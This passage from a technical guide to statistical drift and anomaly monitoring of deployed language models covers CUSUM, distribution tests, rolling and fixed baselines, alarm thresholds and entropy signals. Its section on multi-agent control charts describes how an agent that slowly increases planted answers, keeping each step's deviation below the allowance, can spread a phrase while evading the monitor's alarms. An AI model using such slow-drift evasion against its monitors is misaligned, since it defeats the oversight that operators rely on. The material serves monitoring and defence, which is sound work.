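A CUSUM needs individual scores or separate batches as its input, not rolling averages. Consecutive rolling averages share most of their data, and the first one isn't available until the window is full. Şenol's original monitor averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A CUSUM on the raw values, with the first 30 turns as its baseline, was much faster to detect an artificial shift that started at turn 31. When the shift was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the CUSUM raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45 percent of simulated streams.

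### Comparing whole distributions

Some faults change the spread of the scores without changing the mean. If the scores for half the extractions fell to 0.02 and the rest rose to 0.18, the mean would still be 0.10, but the standard deviation would rise from 0.05 to 0.08. A monitor can detect this by comparing all the scores in the recent window with all those in a reference window.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the full distributions of recent and reference scores. For each possible score x, it calculates the share of scores in each window at or below x. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. With 200 recent scores and 2,000 reference scores, a difference of about 0.10 is significant at the 5 percent level. Because the test covers any difference between the distributions, it is less sensitive to simple shifts than a test of the mean. If the scores are normally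 distributed and all move together, a difference of 0.10 corresponds to a shift of about 0.25 standard deviations, while a test of the mean at the same level can detect a shift of about 0.15.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examined several distribution tests under daily monitoring. With batches of 200 samples, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave the best balance between detecting a strong drift and avoiding false alarms. Maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on the similarity of pairs of observations, had few false alarms but detected almost nothing. Even when nothing had changed, the population stability index (PSI) raised alarms on nearly all 30 days if batches contained fewer than 200 samples.

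Random variation probably explains the population stability index (PSI) result. To calculate the index, the software sorts the scores into bins, finds the proportion of each window's scores in each bin (p for one window, q for the other), and sums (p − q) × log(p/q) over the bins. When the distribution of scores hasn't changed, the expected total is roughly (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bins and n and m are the numbers of scores in the two windows. For ten bins and 100 scores in each window, that is 0.18. Operators often use a fixed limit such as 0.2 regardless of sample size, so small windows will frequently exceed it even without a change.

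### Adaptive windows

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) chooses the window length from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* so that users wouldn't have to guess how quickly changes would occur. The window grows while the scores stay stable. As new scores arrive, ADWIN considers several places to split the window and compares the average score before each split with the average after it. If the two averages differ by more than a limit, ADWIN discards the older part and reports a change.

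For scores between 0 and 1, the limit used in practice is:

ε = √((2/m) × σ² × log(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × log(2/δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the whole window, and m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts. δ′ is the chosen error rate divided by the logarithm of the window length.

Tail probabilities are a convenient input for ADWIN because they already lie between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5 in normal operation. Suppose q averages 0.50 over 300 older responses and 0.30 over 100 newer ones, so recent uncertainty is unusually high. With a variance of 0.09 and an error rate of 0.01, the limit is 0.19, so ADWIN discards the older 300. The limit is cautious, since the difference of 0.20 that barely exceeds it is about six standard errors. It is cautious because it guarantees bounds on false alarms without assuming a particular distribution.

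A mistake in the formula can disable the detector without any visible error. Şenol's first version of ADWIN never raised an alarm because the code omitted the variance term. Testing every detector on data with an artificial shift before deployment would reveal such a mistake.

### Fixed and rolling baselines

After ADWIN discards the older scores, it treats the new level as normal. Any baseline continually re-estimated from recent traffic does the same. The simplest version, which *How to spot outliers* (2026) calls the rolling z-score, subtracts the mean of the preceding w observations from the latest one and divides by their standard deviation. It can find values that are unusual compared with recent behaviour even if they are within the historical range.

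With a rolling baseline, the operator has only a limited time to notice a lasting shift. Suppose extraction scores jump by 0.02 in a service with 200 extractions a day, and the monitor compares each day with the previous seven. The standard error of the difference is 0.05 × √(1/200 + 1/1,400), or 0.0038. On the first day, the gap is 5.3 standard errors. As changed days enter the baseline, the gap shrinks to 3.0 standard errors on the fourth day, 2.3 on the fifth, and zero from the eighth day on. Log-probability tracking has the same limitation when it compares the latest day with the day before.

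Slow drift may never trigger an alarm. Suppose mean entropy for extraction instead rises by 0.0005 a day. The previous seven days are four days old on average, so the expected gap between today's mean and theirs is 0.002, or about 0.5 standard errors. The expected gap stays the same every day, even as entropy doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 over 200 days.

With a fixed baseline, the gap between the daily mean and the baseline grows as the drift continues. If the baseline is well estimated, the standard error of a daily mean is 0.0035, and the expected gap reaches three standard errors after about 21 days, when the mean is still only 0.11. Averaging the latest seven days before comparing them with the fixed baseline shortens this to about 11 days, as does a CUSUM of the daily means with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

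Recent data make an especially poor baseline when the decline starts immediately. Şenol gave three models 100-turn tasks such as tracking a warehouse's stock. When the input included the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20, even when the questions became no harder. Accuracy was already falling before a monitor could collect normal turns from the same conversation. Comparing each turn with the same turn in earlier conversations wouldn't help if accuracy had fallen in those too, so the baseline has to come from conversations in which the model performed well.

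### When normal behaviour moves

A fixed baseline fails when the system is supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini and learned by asking each other questions. The answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to update their memories to stay accurate. At each step, the monitor reduced all five agents' answers to one number that represented the state of the group.

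With a baseline fixed from steps 100 to 300, this number drifted below the limits and triggered repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning. With a rolling baseline of the previous 200 steps, it mostly stayed within the limits.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent replace some of its answers with a planted phrase, starting at step 400. When the share of planted answers rose to 75 percent within 10 steps, the rolling chart raised several alarms. When the same rise took 800 steps, the chart mostly stayed within its limits while the other agents' accuracy declined. A larger simulation used simple rules instead of the language model and had 100,000 agents, each with about 1,000 contacts. In it, 100 agents that slowly increased their planted answers spread the phrase to 57 percent of the others without increasing the alarm rate.

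Replacing the chart with a CUSUM wouldn't remove the weakness if the baseline still rolled. Once the baseline contains only observations from after a shift, new observations look normal, and the CUSUM would have only the evidence it had accumulated while the shift was entering the baseline. A saboteur could prevent even that accumulation by keeping each step's deviation below the allowance k. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and detect every sufficiently slow attack.

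A short rolling baseline also raises more false alarms than expected for a given limit, because its standard deviation is a rough estimate. Helm and colleagues give a formula for the false-alarm rate when observations are independent and normally distributed. With 200 observations in the baseline, a limit of three standard deviations gives a rate of about 0.3 percent per check. With seven observations, such as the previous week's daily means, the same limit gives a rate of 3.1 percent.

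### Using both baselines

Running both baselines helps the operator distinguish recent changes from older ones. If both trigger an alarm, the scores have probably jumped in the past few days. If only the fixed baseline does, the scores have drifted slowly or settled at a new level some time ago. If only the rolling baseline does, the scores have moved suddenly but are close to their original level. This could happen when the extraction score has drifted up to 0.12 and a new release brings it back to 0.10. The release would be worth investigating even though the scores look normal.

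A compromise is to compare two rolling baselines of different lengths. The retailer Target uses this approach in a system that asks a language model to rate the relevance of search results and recommendations from 1 to 10. The system runs every four hours and, as Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, explain, makes two checks:

- **Abrupt change.** It compares the latest run with the previous seven days, giving more weight to runs with more ratings. A fall of 1.5 points triggers a warning, and a fall of 2.5 points triggers a critical alert. A rise of 2 points also triggers an alert, because a sudden improvement is more likely to be a data problem.
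- **Gradual change.** It compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average. A fall of 1 point triggers a warning, and a fall of 2 points triggers a critical alert.

The second check would work well on the drifting extraction scores. The seven-day data is on average 11.5 days newer than the 30-day data, so the expected gap between the two average scores is 0.0058. This is 4.9 standard errors, allowing for the seven days that the two averages share.

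Target's limits are much less sensitive to slow decline. If relevance ratings fell by 0.05 points a day, or 1.5 points a month, the gap between the two averages would settle at about 0.6 points and the monitor would not raise an alert. A third comparison, against a fixed baseline, would catch this decline. Nesen and colleagues describe the limits as the operators' initial choices and haven't yet measured false alarms or detection delays.

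### Responses that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume independent responses, but a user who asks one difficult question often asks another. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for treating a deployed model's interactions as a dependent sequence, because earlier answers, user feedback and tool results influence later requests.

Even mild dependence between scores causes many false alarms. Suppose neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.3, scores two places apart have a correlation of 0.3² = 0.09, and so on. For long windows, this multiplies the variance of the mean by (1 + 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 1.86, and the standard error by 1.36. A limit set at three standard errors, calculated as if the scores were independent, is then only 2.2 true standard errors away. The chance of a false alarm in either direction rises about tenfold,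 from 0.27 to 2.8 percent per check.

Sessions can have a larger effect. If a window contains complete sessions of ten responses, and any two responses in the same session have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. The three-standard-error limit is then equivalent to a limit of 1.8 standard errors, and the false-alarm rate is about 7 percent.

The simplest remedy is to average each session and treat the session averages as the observations. A window of 400 responses then becomes 40 sessions. Another remedy is to calculate Z for many windows in the reference period and measure its actual standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1.36 instead of 1, the operator should raise the limit from 3 to 4.1. Neither remedy fully protects against one customer sending hundreds of similar requests in separate sessions. Limiting each customer's share of the window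 reduces that risk.

### Daily and weekly cycles

Uncertainty can also vary with the time of day. Suppose uncertainty on the extraction task averages 0.09 during the day and 0.12 at night, when customers in another region send longer documents. If a third of the traffic arrives at night, the overall mean is 0.10. The mean of a window of 100 night-time responses would be about four standard errors above that, and the monitor would raise a false alarm every night.

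A window of exactly seven days includes each hour of the week once, so the weekly cycle has little effect on its average. Shorter windows need a baseline that accounts for the time of day. With a four-week reference period, a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours in a week would be based on only four hours of data. An alternative is to estimate 24 hourly averages and one weekend adjustment, which is only 25 numbers but assumes that weekends change every hour by the same amount.

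A cyclical baseline can hide a recurring fault. If the provider switches to a compressed model at busy times each day, the switch will become part of the baseline. Sending a fixed test prompt at both busy and quiet times can distinguish such a switch from a daily change in customers' requests.

### Windows by count or by time

A window of the last 400 responses has a fixed nominal standard error, but it may cover ten minutes for a popular task and three weeks for a rare one. Using the last hour instead keeps the data recent, but the standard error then changes with volume. With 400 extractions in an hour, the standard error is 0.0025, so a rise of 0.0075 is three standard errors. With only 25, the standard error is 0.01, and a rise of at least 0.0075 would occur by chance 23 percent of the time. A time-based monitor should therefore use Z, with n set to the actual number of responses, instead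 of a fixed limit on the mean.

Each window also needs a minimum number of responses, because the average of a few skewed scores isn't normally distributed. An operator could check each task type hourly, but only when it has at least 50 new responses. For a task with ten requests a day, that would mean one check every five days. Between checks, the maximum and the tail probability can still flag individual responses.

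## Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor raises an alarm when its statistic passes a limit that the operator chooses. A low limit causes alarms when nothing has changed, and a high one delays or prevents the detection of real faults.

### Four measures and their units

The false-alarm rate is how often the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Sensitivity is the share of real anomalies that trigger an alarm. The average run length is the expected number of checks before an alarm, which should be high in normal operation and low after a change. The detection delay is the number of responses, tokens or hours between a change and the alarm.

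A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is meaningful only if its unit is stated. In a service with 100,000 responses a day, a rate of 1 percent per response produces 1,000 false alarms a day, while 1 percent per hourly check produces about one every four days. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a third unit, the share of safe sequences that the monitor flags on at least one step. If safe sequences have 20 independent steps, each with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the monitor flags about 18 percent of them.

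Sensitivity figures need a unit, such as per check or per lasting shift. If the mean of a statistic shifts by one standard deviation (SD), a limit of three SDs catches the shift in only 2.3 percent of checks, but will almost certainly catch it eventually if it lasts. Delay figures can also mislead because they usually cover only the faults that the monitor detected, so a monitor that catches only obvious faults may appear fast.

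### From a limit to a number of alarms

Suppose the statistic is normally distributed, successive checks are independent and the monitor alarms at three SDs in either direction. The chance of a false alarm is 0.27 percent per check, so the average run length is 1/0.0027, or about 370 checks. With hourly checks, that is about 15 days.

Individual run lengths vary widely around this average. *Symmetric Xbar Charts Sensitivity to Nonnormality and Control Limit Estimation* (2017) gives their standard deviation as 369.9 checks, almost the same as the mean. Half of all runs end within 256 checks and one in ten within 39, so a false alarm on the second day doesn't prove that the limit is wrong.

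An operator with 50 task types makes 1,200 checks a day, so the same limit produces about three false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a month across all 50 requires a false-alarm rate of one in 36,000 checks, or a limit of about 4.2 SDs. At this higher limit, a window needs about twice as many responses to have the same chance of detecting a given shift.

### Why the true rate differs

This arithmetic doesn't hold for overlapping windows, because successive checks aren't independent. Suppose the monitor checks the latest 24 hours of responses every hour. The statistic still exceeds three SDs in 0.27 percent of checks, but those checks cluster because each window shares 23 hours with the one before. A false alarm lasts about four checks on average, and a new one begins roughly every two months. The formula for independent checks would give one every 15 days for hourly checks and one a year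 for daily checks.

Skewed or heavy-tailed scores cause more false alarms than normally distributed scores would. Suppose extraction scores have a mean of 0.10 and an SD of 0.05 but follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. About 1.5 percent of individual scores then exceed the upper three-SD limit, 11 times the share under a normal distribution. At 4.2 SDs, the share is 0.43 percent, about 300 times the normal share. The discrepancy is larger at stricter limits because the normal curve fits worst in the far tail.

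Averaging reduces the error. For means of 50 such scores, the false-alarm rate is close to normal theory at a limit of three standard errors, but still about four times the normal-theory rate at 4.2 standard errors. An EWMA also averages out some of the skew. Borror, Montgomery and Runger showed that an EWMA chart can have an average run length reasonably close to the normal-theory value even when the data are skewed or heavy-tailed. In *Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations*, Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti (2011) ran more extensive simulations, looked at the median and percentiles of the run length as well as its average, and cautioned against relying on the chart with some types of non-normal data.

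A normality test does little to prevent false alarms caused by skewed data. The trade website iSixSigma describes a mildly skewed distribution that passes such a test more than half the time with samples of 50, yet produces a false alarm every 101 points on a chart of individual values.

### Speed against false alarms

The next table compares a three-SD limit on individual checks with a two-sided CUSUM that has an allowance k of 0.5 and a limit h of 5. The figures are average run lengths in checks. Those for the shift of 0.25 SD come from the software company JMP, and the rest come from *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

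| Shift | Three-SD limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 SD | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 SD | 155 | 38 |
| 1 SD | 44 | 10 |
| 2 SD | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 SD | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects a one-SD shift about four times as fast as a simple limit on individual checks, and it gives fewer false alarms. Raising the simple limit to 3.07 SDs would match CUSUM's rate of one false alarm per 465 checks, but detecting the shift would then take about 52 checks instead of 44. The simple limit is faster only for very large shifts, which is why many operators of control charts run both.

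An approximation lets an operator calculate these run lengths for other limits. For a total that tracks rises, it is:

Average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

Here Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For a one-SD shift, Δ is 0.5 and b is 6.166, which gives an average of 10.3 checks before an alarm. With no shift, Δ is −0.5 and the average is 938 checks. Since the total that tracks falls can also raise a false alarm, the average run length for the pair is half that, or 469. The results of 10.3 and 469 are close to the published values of 10.38 and 465.44.

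The formula also shows why a strict false-alarm target slows detection less with CUSUM than with a limit on individual checks. As h rises, the average number of checks between false alarms grows exponentially, while the delay in detecting a shift grows only linearly. To average 36,000 checks between false alarms, CUSUM needs an h of about 9.3, and it then detects a one-SD shift in 19 checks. A limit of 4.2 SDs on individual checks has the same false-alarm rate but takes about 1,400 checks to detect that shift, which is almost two months if checks run hourly.

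### Ways to set the limit

The simplest way to set a limit is to calculate it from the normal distribution, as above. This requires no further data, but the false-alarm rate is correct only if the checks are independent, the statistic is normally distributed and the baseline is accurate.

A second way to set the limit is to use a quantile of held-out normal traffic. The operator runs the monitor on traffic that played no part in building the baseline and sets the limit at, say, the level that 1 percent of checks exceed. This allows for skew and heavy tails, but it can't support very strict limits. For a false alarm rate of one in 36,000 checks, a single task type checked hourly would need at least four years of data.

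The quantile can also apply to whole sequences. Schirmer and colleagues set one threshold for a safety signal and flag a sequence if the signal ever crosses it. They compared two ways of choosing the threshold from labelled examples. Conformal risk control keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target on average over possible calibration sets. With 199 safe sequences and a target of 5 percent, it chooses the most sensitive threshold that flags no more than 9 of them. The stricter method keeps the rate below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets. If that share is 90 percent, an exact binomial bound would allow only 5 of the 199 sequences to be flagged.

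A third way is to simulate many streams of normal traffic, run the monitor on each and record the highest value the statistic reaches. If the operator sets the limit at the 95th percentile of these maxima, about 5 percent of normal streams will raise an alarm. The simulation accounts for skew, overlapping windows and repeated checks without a formula. The operator should build the streams from whole sessions or days of real traffic, because drawing individual responses at random would remove the correlation between neighbouring scores.

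| Method | Main assumption | False-alarm guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Normal theory | Independent, normal checks and an accurate baseline | Exact rate per check |
| Held-out quantile | Future normal traffic is exchangeable with the held-out traffic | Maximum rate per check or sequence, on average over calibration sets |
| Simulated streams | Simulated streams behave like live ones | Approximate rate per stream |
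| Sequential guarantee | Evidence doesn't grow on average while nothing has changed | Maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm, or minimum average run length |

### Sequential guarantees

The last method in the table treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, at each check, multiplies it by a factor that is larger for more unusual scores. For a tail probability q, one such factor is 0.5/√q. A q of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, while a q of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71.

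If q is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever happened earlier, the factor averages 1. The money is then a martingale, which means its expected next value equals its current value. An e-process is a more general version that can lose money on average. In either case, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs and however often it checks.

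A conformal martingale applies this idea to ranks. The monitor ranks each score among all the earlier ones, which makes the values of q independent if the scores are exchangeable. Ranking every new score against one fixed reference doesn't give the same guarantee, because an error in the reference affects every later bet. However, Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed models.

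A single series of bets also responds poorly to a late change. In normal operation, the factor 0.5/√q reduces the logarithm of the money by 0.19 per check on average. After 1,000 ordinary checks, almost nothing is left, and the monitor would have to recover that loss before raising an alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) solve this problem in *E-detectors* by starting a new series of bets at every check. One way to combine the series is to add up their money. If nothing has changed, the total grows on average by at most the one unit added at each check. Setting the limit at 36,000 units therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 36,000 checks. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors are the first methods with a provable average run length for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown.

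The guarantee makes detection somewhat slower. After a one-SD shift in normally distributed scores, the factor 0.5/√q increases the logarithm of the money by about 0.42 per check, so reaching 36,000 takes roughly 25 checks. A CUSUM with the same average run length takes 19.

An operator who doesn't know the size of the shift can average several e-detectors that use different betting strategies. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average keeps the same guarantee on run length. Averaging has this advantage over running several windows side by side.

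A minimum average run length still allows false alarms to recur. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives methods that control either the average run length or the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It includes an example with dependent data, but the operator still has to specify how normal observations may depend on one another.

The guarantee can also fail in practice. Schirmer and colleagues compared their simple thresholds with two monitors based on e-processes, using step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. One of the e-process monitors exceeded its false-alarm targets of 5 and 10 percent on solutions by Mistral-7B, possibly because of errors in the probability densities that these monitors estimate from calibration data. The two e-process monitors detected more of the wrong solutions than the simple thresholds, but much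 later. The simple thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a solution.

### SHIFT-JEV: limits from simulated streams

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used simulated streams to set alarm thresholds for a language model that chooses from a fixed list of options, such as categories for a customer's message. They monitored several scores, including the model's highest probability, its entropy and a "risk" score trained to predict errors. A drift score measured how far the model's internal representation of an input was from those of normal inputs.

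Saeed and colleagues set all the limits so that at most 5 percent of unshifted streams would raise an alarm. For CUSUM, they used an allowance of 0.5 and set the limit at the 95th percentile of the maxima from 200 simulated streams without a shift. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare windows of 25 items with the reference, and a chi-square test to compare how often the model chose each answer in a window of 50 items with the normal frequencies.

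Each test stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 items of which 25, 50 or 100 percent came from a shifted source. There were 50 streams for each source and percentage. The table shows the percentage of streams in which each detector found the shift when all of the last 200 items were shifted, for the model Qwen3-4B:

| Detector | New subject area | Requests outside the options | Changed answer frequencies | Altered options | False alarms |
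|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, highest probability | 97 | 94 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| CUSUM, entropy | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| CUSUM, drift | 98 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| CUSUM, risk | 97 | 98 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, risk | 99 | 96 | 0 | 33 | 7 |
| Chi-square, answers | 94 | 98 | 99 | 64 | 10 |

The choice of score mattered more than the choice of test. Entropy and the highest probability come from the same distribution over the options, but CUSUM detected a new subject area in 6 percent of streams with one and 97 percent with the other. The CUSUMs on drift and risk usually detected a new subject area or requests outside the options after only 2 to 13 items.

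Only the chi-square test could detect a change in how often each answer was correct, and it needed about 36 items. The other detectors could not detect the change because each input still looked normal and the model was just as confident. This kind of shift also did little harm to accuracy. It resembles a change in task mix, which an operator can monitor directly by tracking each task type's share of traffic.

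The 12 observed false-alarm rates, from two models and six detectors, ranged from 2 to 10 percent and averaged 5.2 percent. Saeed and colleagues conclude that their limits were somewhat optimistic, but the average is close to the 5 percent target, and each rate comes from few streams. A limit based on 200 simulated streams is also imprecise, because only ten of the streams' maxima lie above the 95th percentile.

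Even if the false-alarm rate is exactly 5 percent per stream, a detector monitoring streams of 400 items would raise roughly one false alarm every 7,800 items. A service that processes 10,000 items a day would average more than one false alarm a day from each detector.

### Correcting for many task types

The limit of 4.2 SDs for 50 task types comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the total false-alarm rate by the number of tests. This keeps the expected number of false alarms on target even when the tests are correlated. The limit rises slowly as tests are added. Checking three statistics over three window lengths for each task type increases the number of tests from 50 to 450, but raises the limit only from 4.2 to about 4.7 SDs.

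The operator can divide the allowance of one false alarm a month unequally among the task types. A type where mistakes are dangerous, such as medical questions, could get half of it. Its limit would then be about 3.4 SDs, and the limit for each of the other 49 types would be about 4.3 SDs.

Another correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The monitor ranks the 50 tail probabilities from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.10/50. It flags that task type and all those ranked before it. If several types have changed, this detects more of them than the Bonferroni correction at the same 10 percent level. But when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, and running the procedure hourly at 10 percent can raise false alarms in up to 10 percent of hours, or about 2.4 times a day. It is therefore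 better for deciding which task types to examine after an alarm than for deciding when to wake an engineer.

### Base rates

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low, because anomalies are rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 is anomalous, and the monitor flags 90 percent of anomalous responses and 1 percent of normal ones. Among 100,000 responses, 100 are anomalous, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal responses. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 percent, are true.

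In general, if π is the share of anomalous responses, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then:

Share of alarms that are true = πs/(πs + (1 − π)f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 percent for half the alarms to be true. Raising the sensitivity to 100 percent would increase the share of true alarms only from 8.3 to 9.1 percent.

The same monitor can be useful for one model and almost useless for another, because the share of alarms that are true depends on how often the model is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues tested two models on mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90 percent and Mistral-7B solved 26 percent. Using Mistral's own token log-probabilities as the signal and allowing a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent, they detected about half of its wrong solutions. At those rates, 83 percent of the alarms on Mistral would be true, compared with 16 percent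 on Claude Haiku 4.5 if the same rates applied.

For a monitor that detects system changes, the base rate is the number of real changes per year. If two real changes occur each year and the monitor detects both, a threshold that allows one false alarm a month produces 14 alarms a year, of which 2 are true.

### The costs of misses and false alarms

The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms and missed anomalies are. SAS, a statistical software company, lists economic cost, average run lengths and error probabilities as three criteria for designing a CUSUM.

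For a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5, raising the limit h by 1 divides the number of false alarms by about 2.7 and adds two checks to the delay in detecting a one-SD shift. Suppose checks run hourly, a fault occurs twice a year and each hour of an undetected fault costs $500. The longer delay then costs $2,000 a year. If each false alarm costs $200 to investigate, raising the limit saves money only when the monitor currently produces more than about 16 false alarms a year.

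If an undetected fault cost $5,000 an hour, the break-even point would be about 160 false alarms a year. A limit this low may not work as intended, because engineers who receive three false alarms a week are likely to stop investigating them carefully. The calculation also assumes that the operator can put a price on a fault, which a safety team may not be able to do for a rare but severe failure. The team might instead work out how many alarms it can investigate properly and choose the lowest limit that produces no more than that.

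### Two-level alarms and persistence rules

An operator can reduce the time engineers spend on false alarms by having software check the weaker alarms first. For example, three SDs could trigger a warning and 4.2 SDs an alert to an engineer. After a warning, the software might run a fixed test prompt, collect more samples or send a few responses to a human reviewer. With 50 task types and hourly checks, the lower threshold would produce about three false warnings a day, which software can handle easily.

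A persistence rule alerts the engineer only if the deviation lasts. Suppose that after each warning the monitor waits for a completely new window and alerts the engineer if that window is also at least 2.3 SDs from the baseline in the same direction. The chance of a false alert is 0.0027 × 0.0107, or about one in 35,000 checks, almost the same as with a single limit of 4.2 SDs. But if a lasting fault shifts the statistic by three SDs, the two-step rule has a 38 percent chance of detecting it from any one check, compared with 12 percent for the single limit.

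If a persistence rule requires a second high window before alerting, that window must contain new responses. With 24-hour windows and hourly checks, requiring three high results in a row would remove few false alarms, because false alarms already last about four checks on average. A persistence rule also delays every alert and can miss a short burst, so extreme deviations should trigger an alert immediately.

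Requiring persistence is different from adding extra rules that can each trigger an alarm. Factories often add "run rules", such as an alarm after several consecutive points on the same side of the mean. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL, all eight common rules together reduced the delay in detecting a one-SD shift from 43.9 checks to 9.7, but they also reduced the average time between false alarms from 370 checks to about 88. CUSUM detects the shift almost as fast, with about a fifth as many false alarms.

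Some operators may want the system to become more cautious automatically after an alarm. Saeed and colleagues had their model switch to a stricter threshold after an alarm and answer only when its risk score was below it. On MMLU questions, the switch reduced the share of streams in which the smaller model's error rate exceeded a target of 10 percent from 98 to 44 percent. But on requests that often fell outside the available options, that share rose from 20 to 38 percent. The model answered fewer of these requests after the switch, but the answers it still gave were no safer. Operators therefore need to test any automatic response along with the alarm.

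### Testing with replayed traffic and injected faults

Before relying on a monitor, the operator can run it on stored traffic in the original order and count the alarms. This traffic must be separate from the data used to set the limit. A short test reveals only serious errors. If three months of normal traffic produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as one a month, because a monitor with that rate has a 5 percent chance of producing no alarms in three months.

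The operator can also measure the monitor's sensitivity by adding a fault to replayed traffic. The simplest method is to add a fixed amount, such as 0.02, to every extraction score after a chosen time. The operator repeats this with different starting times and amounts, and records how often the monitor raises an alarm within a day of the fault and how long it takes to do so. An alarm before the fault begins counts as false.

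Adding a fixed amount to the scores tests the monitor's arithmetic, but a real fault may change them in other ways. A more realistic test is to send the stored requests to a deliberately damaged system, such as a heavily compressed model or one with part of its system prompt missing. Some faults should lower uncertainty, because a monitor that detects rises well may still have an error in its code for detecting falls.

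The tests should also include faults that affect only some responses. When Saeed and colleagues reduced the share of shifted items from 100 to 50 percent on Qwen3-4B, the chi-square test still detected 99 percent of streams with a new subject area, but its detection rate for altered options fell from 64 to 27 percent. The number of test streams also matters. With 50 streams, an observed detection rate of 90 percent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish a monitor that detects 85 percent of faults from one that detects 95 percent.

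## What uncertainty alarms detect and what they miss

The argument for uncertainty alarms rests on three premises:

1. Faults change the model's uncertainty.
2. The change is larger than the normal variation in uncertainty.
3. The change comes early enough for a person or a program to act on the alarm.

An alarm is useful against a fault only if all three premises hold for that fault. Experiments support each premise for some faults and contradict it for others.

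### Wrong answers tend to have higher entropy

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH500 and kept the 9,951 that were not empty. Mean token entropy was 0.177 nats in correct responses and 0.371 in incorrect ones. When an incorrect response was compared with a correct one, the incorrect one had the higher mean entropy 74.6 percent of the time, which is an AUC of 0.746. The highest token entropy in a response and the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens had lower AUCs, of 0.677 and 0.724.

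Part of this gap could arise because hard questions both raise entropy and cause errors. To rule that out, Ding and colleagues compared responses to the same question. The model gave both correct and incorrect answers to 463 questions, and the incorrect answers had higher mean entropy on 88 percent of those questions. Each mean pools all the tokens from several responses, so a single response gives a less reliable signal than these pooled means.

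An AUROC of 0.746 is too low for checking individual answers. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5 percent of correct responses would flag only about 24 percent of incorrect ones.

Entropy was also least informative where the model was weakest. The model's errors had high entropy on questions it usually answered correctly but lower entropy on questions it almost always failed. An entropy monitor would therefore detect occasional errors more easily than a lack of ability.

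### Confident errors

Models can also give wrong answers with low entropy, even on questions they can answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using questions from TriviaQA and a similar collection, Natural Questions. They selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly, then changed the wording around each question and collected the resulting wrong answers. Between 9 and 43 percent of these errors came with high certainty.

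Repeated sampling also misses many confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) measured certainty by the probability of the answer and by semantic entropy. Even with the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, many of the wrong answers counted as certain. If all ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia, the semantic entropy is zero, the same as if all ten named Canberra.

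*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) describes two further complications. First, a model trained to decline questions it can't answer produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy can't distinguish a refusal from a confident correct answer. As training makes refusals more common, entropy becomes less useful for finding false answers. Second, the usual link between high entropy and false answers reverses on requests for citations, and only an external lookup can show whether a reference exists.

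### Repetition loops

Some models get stuck repeating a phrase or passage until they reach the length limit. Each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, so entropy falls towards zero. An alarm that responds only to high entropy will miss these loops, so a monitor also needs a lower entropy limit.

A lower limit in standard deviations doesn't work for every task. In the three-task example, a story score near zero is almost five standard deviations below the mean for stories, but an extraction score of exactly zero is only two below the mean for extraction. The tail probability q works better here. If normal extractions almost never score below 0.02, a looping extraction at 0.01 gets a very low q.

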